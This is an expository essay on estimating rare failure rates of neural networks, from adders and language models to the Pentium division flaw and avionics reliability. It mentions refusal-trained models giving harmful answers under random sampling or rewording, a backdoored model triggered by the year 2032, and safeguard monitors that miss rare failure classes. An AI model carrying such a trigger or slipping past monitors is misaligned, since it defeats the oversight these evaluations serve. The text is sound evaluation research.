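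In the recursive version, the program adds one column and then calls itself to add the rest. Each call resets the network's memory, so what it does next depends only on two neighbouring columns, which can hold only a finite number of combinations of values. Cai and colleagues built a set of 20,181 sums that covers every combination, assuming that both numbers have the same length and no leading zeros. The network handled every sum correctly, which proves that it adds such numbers correctly at any length.

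Recursion removes the difficulty with rare carry chains, because this network handles a carry through 100 columns by repeating the same step 100 times. A carry that long almost never occurs in random sums, but the step, in which a carry arrives at a column whose digits add up to 9, occurs in about one column in 20.

A version without recursion also passed every addition test, on numbers of up to 5,000 digits. But it carries its memory from one column to the next, so no finite set of tests could prove that it is always right. On quicksort, the version without recursion sorted every test list of up to seven numbers but none of the lists of 70, while the recursive version sorted every list. A single list of ten numbers was enough to check every case that could arise in the recursive version.

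The main limitation is that researchers need the correct program to build the set of checks, and they also used its steps to train the network. The method therefore cannot find errors in a task whose rule nobody knows. It also becomes impractical when the inputs vary too much to enumerate, as with images of handwritten digits. The proof does not apply directly to a transformer that writes out its working, because the transformer can still attend to all the earlier text at each step.

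### Larger models

Researchers have since tried to produce proofs automatically for larger networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a crosscoder, which describes activity across many layers using a shared set of features. The paper outlines how to turn this description into a proof and tests the approach on a language model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. The bounds are informative within some individual layers but not for the whole model.

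The main obstacle is the accumulation of error. If layer l can magnify a difference by at most a factor Kₗ, and describing that layer adds an error of at most τₗ, the bound on the total error grows as

$$\varepsilon_l\le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\tau_l .$$

If each layer doubles an error, an error at the start grows about a thousandfold over ten layers. The actual errors may largely cancel, but we can't use that in a proof unless someone can explain why they do.

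*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves a narrower result about GPT-2, an early language model. Researchers often study a simpler stand-in for part of a model, and the paper gives a certified limit on how far the two can differ when someone replaces words in a sentence with synonyms. The limits are looser in later layers, where direct searches also found larger differences, so the stand-ins really are less accurate there. Retraining one stand-in cut its certified limit by about 90%. But current verification tools cannot follow the inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff had to check each layer separately.

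Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace the worst-case assumptions in these proofs with estimates of how errors typically combine. This would give useful estimates for larger networks, but they would no longer be certain.

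## Estimating how likely an unseen failure is

When tests find no failure and a proof is out of reach, an evaluator can still try to estimate the tail probability, the chance of an event so rare that ordinary sampling seldom or never shows it. A clean random test gives only an upper bound of about 3/N. Counting failures is expensive too, because measuring a probability P to within a relative error r takes about

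$$\frac{1}{r^2P}$$

random tests. For a one-in-a-million failure and an error of 10%, that is 100 million.

A failure can be rare because few inputs cause it. For example, an adder that always writes its most probable digit gives the same answer to a given sum every time, so only the choice of sum is random. A failure can also be rare on a single input. Most language models choose each word partly at random, so a model may answer the same prompt harmlessly 9,999 times and harmfully once. The probability of drawing an input that can cause a failure is separate from the probability that the model fails on that input, and one can be low when the other is high.

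### Importance sampling on carry chains

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, called the proposal, and then corrects for the change. Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the test distribution, q(x) its probability under the proposal, and F(x) equal 1 if the network fails on x and 0 otherwise. The estimate from N draws is

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F(x_i).$$

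If the proposal makes a failing input a thousand times more common, that input counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average, as long as the proposal can produce every failing input.

Suppose that a network adding ten-digit numbers fails only when a carry from the units passes through all nine other columns, which has probability 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Importance sampling can estimate this probability by drawing the units digits as usual and forcing every other column to add up to 9. A column of random digits adds up to 9 with probability 1/10, so each draw has a weight of 10⁻⁹ to correct for forcing nine columns. In 1,000 draws, about 450 have a carry from the units and make the network fail. This gives an estimate of about 0.45 × 10⁻⁹, or 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, with a relative error of about 3.5%. Testing random sums would take about 1.8 trillion tests to reach the same accuracy.

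Now suppose that the network fails whenever a carry passes through six or more columns. Its true failure rate is 1.8 in a million, but the same proposal still gives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 4,000 times too low, because it never draws a sum with a chain of six, seven or eight columns. Repeated runs would agree closely, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

A less extreme proposal makes each of the ten columns add up to 9 half the time. It can produce every possible sum, and this network fails on one draw in 64. With 100,000 draws, the estimate has a relative error of about 5%. Ordinary random sampling would need about 200 million sums to reach the same error.

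This still relies on the guess that 9s matter. If the network instead failed when the two numbers were equal, the proposal would make the failure harder to find. Two equal digits never add up to 9, so equal numbers would turn up about 1/350 as often as in random sums.

### Getting the guess from the network

Wu and Hilton tried to find a good proposal automatically. They used language models with one, two and four layers that always output the most probable next token. The inputs were random strings of 21 to 34 tokens from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters, Python code and Spanish text. The rare event was that the model produced one particular token. For each distribution they chose up to 256 such tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They had measured these probabilities on 4.3 billion random inputs, but each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

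They tested two forms of importance sampling. One treats each position in the input separately and samples tokens more often if they tend to raise the model's score for the target. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise this score.

Another method estimates the probability of failure without searching for failing inputs. It splits the model's final internal values into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns 65,000 runs into about 4.3 billion synthetic cases. More runs improved the estimates only up to a point, because the parts are not independent.

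Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by

$$\frac{P}{\hat P}-\ln\frac{P}{\hat P}-1,$$

which is zero when the estimate is exact. On the four-layer model, the random walk did best, with an average of 1.48. An estimate 3.8 times too low would get this score, and so would one 11 times too high. Giving the same well-chosen number for every token scored 2.62. The best method was therefore informative, but errors of several times were normal.

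Importance sampling cannot work if nobody can find a failing input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate because the outputs behave as if random. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives an example more relevant to safety, a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

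### Multilevel splitting

A probability of one in a million is the product of six probabilities of one in ten. Multilevel splitting estimates such factors one at a time. It needs a score S that rises as inputs get closer to failure, and a series of thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, the last of which marks failure itself. Then

$$P=\Pr(S\ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K}\Pr(S\ge L_k\mid S\ge L_{k-1}).$$

The procedure for steps of one in ten is:

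1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and score them.
2. Keep the top tenth, and use the lowest score among them as the threshold.
3. Copy these inputs until there are 10,000 again, and change each copy at random, rejecting any change that takes it below the threshold.
4. Score the new inputs and repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches failure.

In the ideal case, splitting estimates a one-in-a-million probability to within about 7% in six rounds. Direct sampling would need nearly 200 million tests to be as accurate. However, the random changes in step 3 add to the computation that splitting requires.

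For a carry that starts in the units column, a natural score is the number of columns it passes through, since it has a one in ten chance of passing through each further column. An evaluator who doesn't know about carries would have to derive the score from the network, for example from how small the margin is between the correct digit and the next most likely one.

As in a guided search, this score helps only if the margin shrinks gradually as inputs approach failure. If a network is equally confident on all sums but wrong whenever a carry passes through seven or more columns, the top tenth is chosen arbitrarily, and the rounds don't move the inputs closer to failure.

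In July 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's models. The method changes a model's internal values instead of its input text because the values can vary smoothly, unlike text. It starts with 2,000 sets of values, scores each by how far the target token leads all others or trails the leader, and keeps the top 40% in each round.

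Its estimates were less biased than those of the earlier methods, but their errors varied widely across tokens. The standard deviation of the error ranged from a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and the kind of input. Repeating a run would not have revealed this variation, since five runs on the same token typically differed by a factor of 1.3 or less.

Many of the worst errors came from an assumption about how the internal values are distributed. Of the estimates for 12 targets with hexadecimal inputs, 11 were at least 1,000 times too low when the internal values were assumed to follow a normal distribution, compared with one under the paper's usual assumption. The method may also count internal values that no text would produce.

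### How the scoring changes the ranking

Wu and Hilton's score is infinite when an estimate is zero, and importance sampling often gives zero for the rarest tokens. They therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a fitted formula before scoring them. Fitting the formula requires true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have in practice.

The July paper replaces the score with

$$\int_{P}^{\hat P}(t-P)(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt .$$

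The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily underestimates are penalised relative to overestimates. The penalties are about equal at α = 1.5, and underestimates are penalised more at higher values. The score is *proper*, meaning an estimator minimises its expected loss by giving its actual best estimate. With α = 2 and ε = 0, it is the same as Wu and Hilton's score.

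The table gives average losses on the four-layer model. (The July paper also corrected an error in the published code for recombination.)

| Method | Wu and Hilton's score, after adjustment | New score, equal costs (α = 1.5) | New score, underestimates cost more (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
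| Recombined internal values | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| Splitting | not tested | 28 | 4,547 |

The first and last columns use nearly the same formula, so the reversal comes mainly from the adjustment. Without the adjustment, most of importance sampling's loss comes from estimates of zero. Recombination beats splitting in the last column because recombination tends to overestimate.

Splitting's lead at equal compute is less certain. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, the "true" value is estimated from only about four events in 4.3 billion runs, so its relative error is nearly 50%. When the researchers removed the least reliable targets, splitting no longer beat recombination on all three models.

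### Rare outputs from a fixed prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) hold the prompt fixed and estimate how often a model's random choices lead to a harmful response. They put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random choices, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them.

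To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues sample responses from an unsafe version of the same model. They create it by shifting the model's internal values in a direction associated with harmful answers. They weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. The estimates generally matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around 10⁻⁴.

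The direct counts used 10,000 responses per prompt, so they cannot confirm estimates far below 10⁻⁴. For one question about making someone feel inferior, the method estimated a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Microsoft's Phi-4, and no experiment has checked an estimate that small.

That figure also applies only to the exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get around the safeguards. For the same question to Phi-4, the highest estimate among the rewordings was 1.5 × 10⁻³, 300 million times higher than for the original wording.

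An evaluator can allow for this by estimating the risk for many prompts. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n .$$

Predictions from 30% of the reworded prompts closely matched the results on the other 70%. Both groups came from the same collection, so this does not test prompts of a different kind.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, published in October, start from two versions of a model, one before and one after training that makes a failure rarer. Let M be the earlier version and N the later one. At each step, they mix the two versions' probabilities for the next token u:

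$$\log p_\alpha(u)=\log p_M(u)+\alpha\,[\log p_M(u)-\log p_N(u)]-\log Z_\alpha ,$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. (This α is unrelated to the one in the scoring formula.) Setting α to −1 gives the later version and 0 the earlier one, while positive values reverse the training and go beyond the starting point.

In one test, the model Qwen3-8B had to write code that compares two secret values without leaking information through its running time. An ordinary equality test counted as a failure. At α = 4.5, the model failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts. The researchers used the probabilities of those 124 outputs to calculate how steeply the logarithm of the failure rate was rising with α at that point, then extended a straight line with that slope back to α = 0 and α = −1.

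For 37 of 41 targets, these estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, at failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. Every target had at least five directly observed failures, so the method is untested on rarer failures.

Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance sampling to the same outputs. On one programming task, its estimate was 77 times too low, and the top of its 95% interval was only 2% of the directly measured rate. The amplified model failed often, but it never wrote any of the faulty programs that the target model wrote. The carry proposal that missed shorter chains had the same problem. The straight-line estimate was only 1.3 times too high on this task, but on other tasks it was 8 times too low and 5 times too high.

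### Estimation from the weights

An evaluator who understands how a failure arises may be able to calculate its probability without seeing it happen. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a model produces an output only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸. The figure of 4.5 in 10 billion for a carry through every column is a similar product, with one factor for each column. Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only because the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

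In May 2026, Wu and colleagues developed a more general calculation for multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks where each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a fixed function to each sum. The method uses a network's weights to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs, without running the network on any of them.

The method starts with the means and covariances of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. If the values entering a layer have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, their weighted sums have mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ, where W is the matrix of weights. The method must then approximate how the layer's fixed function changes this mean and covariance. More accurate versions also track higher-order statistics, called cumulants, which measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution.

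For a network with n values in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε². The best version of the calculation takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough. In experiments with 256 values per layer, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most statistics did worse than sampling.

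The advantage was also large for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output value exceeded a high threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. The relative error stayed below 30% down to probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, at which 5,695 samples would usually include no such event. At much lower probabilities, the method was little better than always estimating zero.

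These results hold for untrained networks with random weights, and the proofs also assume a fixed number of very wide layers. Training gives the weights structure, and a rule that drops a carry after seven columns would be part of that structure. A calculation that treated the weights as random could miss it. Wu and colleagues suggest separating the weights into a structured part and a random part, which may require a record of how training produced the weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls the work an early step. The organisation has opened a public contest on the same random-network problem, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

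### Recognising a failure

All these methods need a way to recognise a failure. For addition, that means knowing the right answer to every sum the method draws. Reichherzer and colleagues could analyse the code or run it. Angell and colleagues relied on language models to judge the responses, and acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

Even a small error rate in the judge can overwhelm a tail probability. Suppose that the true failure rate is P, and that the judge detects a share d of failures and wrongly flags a share f of acceptable outputs. However many samples the evaluator takes, the estimate will approach

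$$dP+f(1-P).$$

If P is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one acceptable output in 10,000, the estimate will be about 100 times too high. If the judge never flags a certain kind of failure, that kind will add nothing to the estimate, however common it is.

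## What a low error rate supports where failure is dangerous

A test result or a tail estimate applies to the distribution of inputs the evaluator chose. It may not apply in service if some classes of input turn up more or less often there.

### From errors in tests to failures in use

Divide the possible inputs into classes that do not overlap. Let uᵢ be the share of inputs in service that belong to class i, and eᵢ the share of class i that the network gets wrong. The failure rate in service is

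$$F=\sum_i u_i e_i .$$

A random test estimates the same sum with the test frequencies pᵢ in place of uᵢ. A network that always gives the same answer to the same input has a fixed set of wrong inputs, but its failure rate can still rise or fall greatly when the mix of inputs changes.

Suppose a class makes up one in a million test inputs but one in a hundred inputs in use, and the network is always wrong on this class and right on everything else. Its error rate is one in a million in tests and 1% in use. A test of a million random inputs has a 37% chance of containing no member of the class. In that case, the evaluator would report an upper bound of three errors per million, but the error rate in use would be more than 3,000 times higher.

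To show that this class causes at most one failure per million uses, the evaluator has to establish that the error rate within the class is at most one in 10,000. That takes about 30,000 error-free tests on inputs from the class. Random sampling would need about 30 billion tests to include that many inputs from the class.

### The Pentium division flaw

Ordinary hardware provides a well-documented precedent. Intel released the Pentium processor in 1993, and in 1994 users learned that it sometimes divided wrongly.

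The Pentium finds a quotient one digit at a time, as in long division, but it works in base 4 and allows the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Let d be the divisor and pₖ the current remainder. The chip looks up a digit qₖ in a table and calculates the next remainder:

$$p_{k+1}=4\,(p_k-q_k d).$$

This works as long as the remainder stays between −8d/3 and 8d/3. The chip uses the leading bits of the divisor and the remainder to select one of the table's 2,048 entries. Five entries near the upper limit contained 0 instead of 2. When the chip reached one of them, it subtracted nothing and then quadrupled a remainder that was already near the limit. The method cannot recover from this, as Edelman (1997) explains in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*.

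Intel blamed a script for leaving out the five entries. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, examined the chip under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. Their pattern suggests that Intel had miscalculated the table's upper boundary.

Five of the 2,048 entries in the Pentium's division table were bad, but only about one random division in nine billion gave a wrong result. Edelman proves that the chip could reach a bad entry only from the entry directly below it, and only if the divisor had six 1s in a row at particular places in its binary form. In one failing case, dividing 4195835 by 3145727 and multiplying the result by 3145727 should have returned 4195835, but the Pentium returned 4195579, as Gwennap (1994) notes in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*.

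### Intel's estimate and IBM's

Intel assumed that all bit patterns were equally likely and that a spreadsheet user did 1,000 divisions a day. On those assumptions, an error occurs once in nine million days, or about 25,000 years. (Intel's published figure was 27,000 years.)

IBM (1994) replied that the numbers in a spreadsheet are not random bits. Many come from decimal arithmetic, and a computer cannot store most decimal fractions exactly. For example, when it calculates 4.1 − 1.1, the result is slightly less than 3. In binary, a number just below 3 contains a long run of 1s, and a divisor with such a run can trigger the error.

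IBM counted divisors that begin with one of the five bad patterns and continue with 32 ones. Only about one random divisor in 14 billion has this form, but in IBM's experiments with simple decimal arithmetic, between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 250 results had it. IBM took 1 in 1,000 as typical and estimated that such a divisor gives a wrong answer with one numerator in 100,000, so one division in 100 million would be wrong. At the 4.2 million divisions a day that IBM assumed, an error would occur about every 24 days.

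The two estimates differ by a factor of about 380,000. The assumed inputs account for a factor of 90, and the assumed number of divisions accounts for a factor of 4,200. More divisions raise the chance of encountering an error only if they involve new inputs, because the chip gives the same answer to the same division every time. Gwennap points out that recalculating a spreadsheet mostly repeats old divisions, since few of the numbers have changed. Much of the factor of 4,200 therefore also comes from disagreement about inputs.

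In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Pratt (1995) measured how strongly the error rate depends on the numbers being divided. In one experiment, a program started from 1 and kept adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing its own results at random. In another, it divided small whole numbers after subtracting a millionth from each.

| Numbers divided | Error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Random, about 7 significant digits | 1 in 40 billion | Pratt |
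| Random, about 16 significant digits | 1 in 9 billion | Pratt |
| Results of simple decimal arithmetic | 1 in 100 million | IBM |
| Results of random arithmetic starting from 1 | 1 in 4 million | Pratt |
| Whole numbers from 1 to 100, each less a millionth | 1 in 400 | Pratt |

The last row includes only errors of at least one part in a million. The rate rises by a factor of 100 million from the top row to the bottom, though the five bad entries are the same throughout.

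Intel was probably closer to the truth about ordinary users. Gwennap calls IBM's rate an extreme upper bound, partly because it doesn't account for how often people divide by whole numbers, which cannot trigger the flaw directly. Shirriff could find only one person who had noticed the error in actual use, a mathematician studying prime numbers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the chip gave no warning and most of the errors were tiny. But the figure of one in nine billion could not establish that ordinary users were safe, because the numbers in real spreadsheets are not random bits. Gwennap estimates that an engineer whose programs did 100 million divisions a day could expect an error about every three months.

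The flaw also shows why careful testing can miss a rare class of inputs. Testers often try to exercise every part of a design that the program can reach, so, as Pratt observes, they will not write tests for the missing entries if they believe those entries are unreachable. Edelman recommends concentrating tests on numbers near the table's boundaries, where mistakes are more likely. Like enriching training data, this works only if someone knows the algorithm well enough to choose the right inputs.

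### Failure rates near one in a billion

Some systems need failure rates far below any discussed in the Pentium dispute. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993).

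Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long it would take to test such a system. If the probability of failure is one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, the mean time to failure is

$$\frac{10}{-\ln(1-10^{-9})}\approx 10^{10}\ \text{hours},$$

or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and a single failure would still give only a rough estimate.

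The same requirement is even stricter when stated per input. A flight-control program handles about ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in ten hours. If any wrong output counts as a failure, the program can be wrong on at most one input in 360 trillion. Testing a million random inputs without finding an error shows only that the error rate is below about three per million. At ten inputs a second, the program could still fail about once every nine hours.

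Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking how much a period without failures should raise confidence. For an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate, the probability of surviving a further t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Anyone who wants an even chance that it will run for a billion hours without failing must first see it do so for a billion hours, or have other strong reasons to trust it.

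Where failure is dangerous, finding and fixing faults one by one is not enough, because the frequent faults appear first and rare ones can remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

These limits depend on how fast tests run. Butler and Finelli note that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough to meet the billion-to-one standard. A small network might also run much faster than its use requires. At a billion tests a second, the 1.1 quadrillion failure-free tests that the flight-control example needs for 95% confidence would take less than two weeks.

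In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisit their earlier paper and agree that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. They deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. But as the number of tests grows, other doubts matter more, such as whether the program that checks the answers is correct. The tests must also represent the inputs in use. If they come from the wrong distribution, running more of them can't make up for it.

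### A safety target for a learned component

When the required failure rate is not very low, developers can derive a performance target for the network from it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The pilot is the main safeguard, so the warning system is allowed to miss up to two signs in 10,000.

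The network examines 12 camera images as the aircraft approaches. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If m is the chance of a miss in each image, and the misses are independent, the chance of failure is

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}m^i(1-m)^{12-i}.$$

The failure rate given by the formula reaches the limit of two in 10,000 when m is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, for which the formula gives about one failure in 20,000. A system can therefore miss very few signs even if its network misses a tenth of all images. Pai also calculates that 26,393 independent samples would be enough to measure the error rate with the necessary precision.

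The independence assumption hides the danger from a rare class. Suppose that the network misses every image of one sign in 1,000, perhaps because of unusual glare, and misses 9.9% of images of all other signs. Its average miss rate is just under 10%, so it meets the requirement for individual images. But the system misses every sign in the rare class, because all 12 images of such a sign have the same glare. Overall, it misses slightly more than one sign in 1,000, which is five times the limit.

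Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, and uses the assumption of independence only to set the requirements. Developers must test the finished system on realistic sequences to check that it meets them. About 15,000 complete approaches without a missed sign would directly support the limit of two in 10,000, with 95% confidence. Pai also warns that the miss rate may change if conditions in service drift from those in the tests.

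### Proofs about a collision-avoidance network

One of the best-known attempts to prove that a safety-related network behaves correctly concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version looked up its instructions in a table of more than two gigabytes. To save memory, engineers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Each network takes the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible instructions, such as a weak left turn or "clear of conflict".

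Katz and colleagues (2017) built a program called Reluplex to check these networks against ten properties they should have. Reluplex searches for an input that violates a property. If it establishes that none exists, it has proved the property for every input in the stated range. For example, it proved that the networks it checked never give "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching.

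Some networks violated other properties. After instructing a weak left turn, one network should have either continued or cancelled the turn when the other aircraft was far above or below, but Reluplex found a case in which it did neither. Reluplex also found violations of a property about distant, slow aircraft in most of the networks that Katz and colleagues checked for that property. On another property, the search ran out of time.

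Even a complete set of such proofs would cover only single instructions, and avoiding a collision takes a series of them. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the networks together with the movement of the aircraft. They found situations in which following the networks' instructions led to a collision, even under generous assumptions such as perfect sensors and another aircraft that flew only in a straight line. They studied this early prototype, not the system that regulators later approved.

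### When no rule defines a failure

The sum over classes also applies to a large language model, but an evaluator often cannot estimate its terms. Nobody has a complete list of the classes. Someone has to judge which outputs count as failures, and the frequency of each class depends on the questions and tasks users give the model.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed this argument with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this claim. The claim could still be true, just as Intel's estimate may have been roughly right for ordinary users even though random bits could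 not show it.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* outlines the three kinds of catastrophic risk covered in Anthropic's August report. One is misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". This rating is a judgement, unlike the upper bound on an adder's error rate, which follows from the number of tests the adder has passed.

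### Monitors and fallbacks

Engineers have a good reply to much of this. A system can be safe even if one of its components is not, provided that something else catches the component's failures. If the component fails at rate f, and the safeguard misses a share s of those failures, the rate of uncaught failures is

$$f\times s.$$

If a component fails once in 10,000 uses and a safeguard misses one in 100 of those failures, one failure gets through per million uses.

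The Pentium shows how well this can work. Software writers worked around the flaw by checking each divisor before dividing. If the divisor was dangerous, the program multiplied both numbers by the same constant, which made the divisor safe and left the quotient unchanged. Pratt reports that a Pentium with this precaution never divides wrongly, and Gwennap put the slowdown at under 5%. The check was possible because engineers had identified the class of dangerous divisors, and a program could recognise them without knowing the correct quotient.

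A learned adder could have a similar safeguard. An old check called casting out nines compares the remainders of the two numbers and their total after division by 9. A single dropped carry puts the total off by a power of ten, which is never a multiple of 9, so the check always catches it, however long the chain of carries. When the check fails, ordinary code can redo the sum. The check misses any error that is a multiple of 9, such as two swapped digits in the answer.

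Developers can also restrict the inputs. If a network is reliable on carries through up to five columns, they could send any sum with a longer run of 9s to ordinary code. The network would then never receive the dangerous inputs, however common they are in the outside world.

The weak point is s, which describes the safeguard's performance on the component's failures, not on ordinary inputs. To show that a safeguard misses at most one failure in 100,000, an evaluator needs to see it catch about 300,000 failures without missing any. The evaluator also can't assume that the safeguard and the component fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately written programs tend to fail together, because some inputs are hard for all of them. A safeguard could catch 99% of failures overall but none in a class of inputs that was rare during testing. If that class later made up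 one use in 100, as in the first example, the safeguard would not reduce the resulting 1% failure rate.

### What a sound claim includes

An evaluator who claims that a learned component is safe enough should state which distribution the claim applies to, which classes of input the tests covered, how anyone searched for others, what bound the results support, and what happens when the component fails. The table gives an example for a network that adds ten-digit numbers.

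| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Distribution | Sums from one company's accounts, with a record of how often each length of carry occurs |
| Classes checked | Ten classes, according to whether the longest carry passes through 0, 1, 2 or up to 9 further columns, with 53,000 random sums from each and no errors |
| Search for other classes | Sums with equal numbers, repeated digits and many zeros, and a comparison with a network of a different design |
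| Bound | At most one error in 10,000 within each of the ten classes |
| Fallback | Casting out nines on every answer, with ordinary code to redo any sum that fails |

Each class needs 53,000 tests instead of 30,000 because the evaluator wants 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold at once. That allows only a 0.5% chance of error for each bound, and −ln 0.005 is about 5.3.

The whole test uses 530,000 sums, about half as many as a random test of a million, and supports a stronger claim about long carries. The failure rate in service is a weighted average of the rates in the ten classes, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. The bound of one in 10,000 therefore holds however often long carries occur, but it may not hold if the mix of sums within a class changes. If the company's accounts contain many small numbers padded with zeros, which random ten-digit sums almost never include, the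 evaluator has to test those separately.
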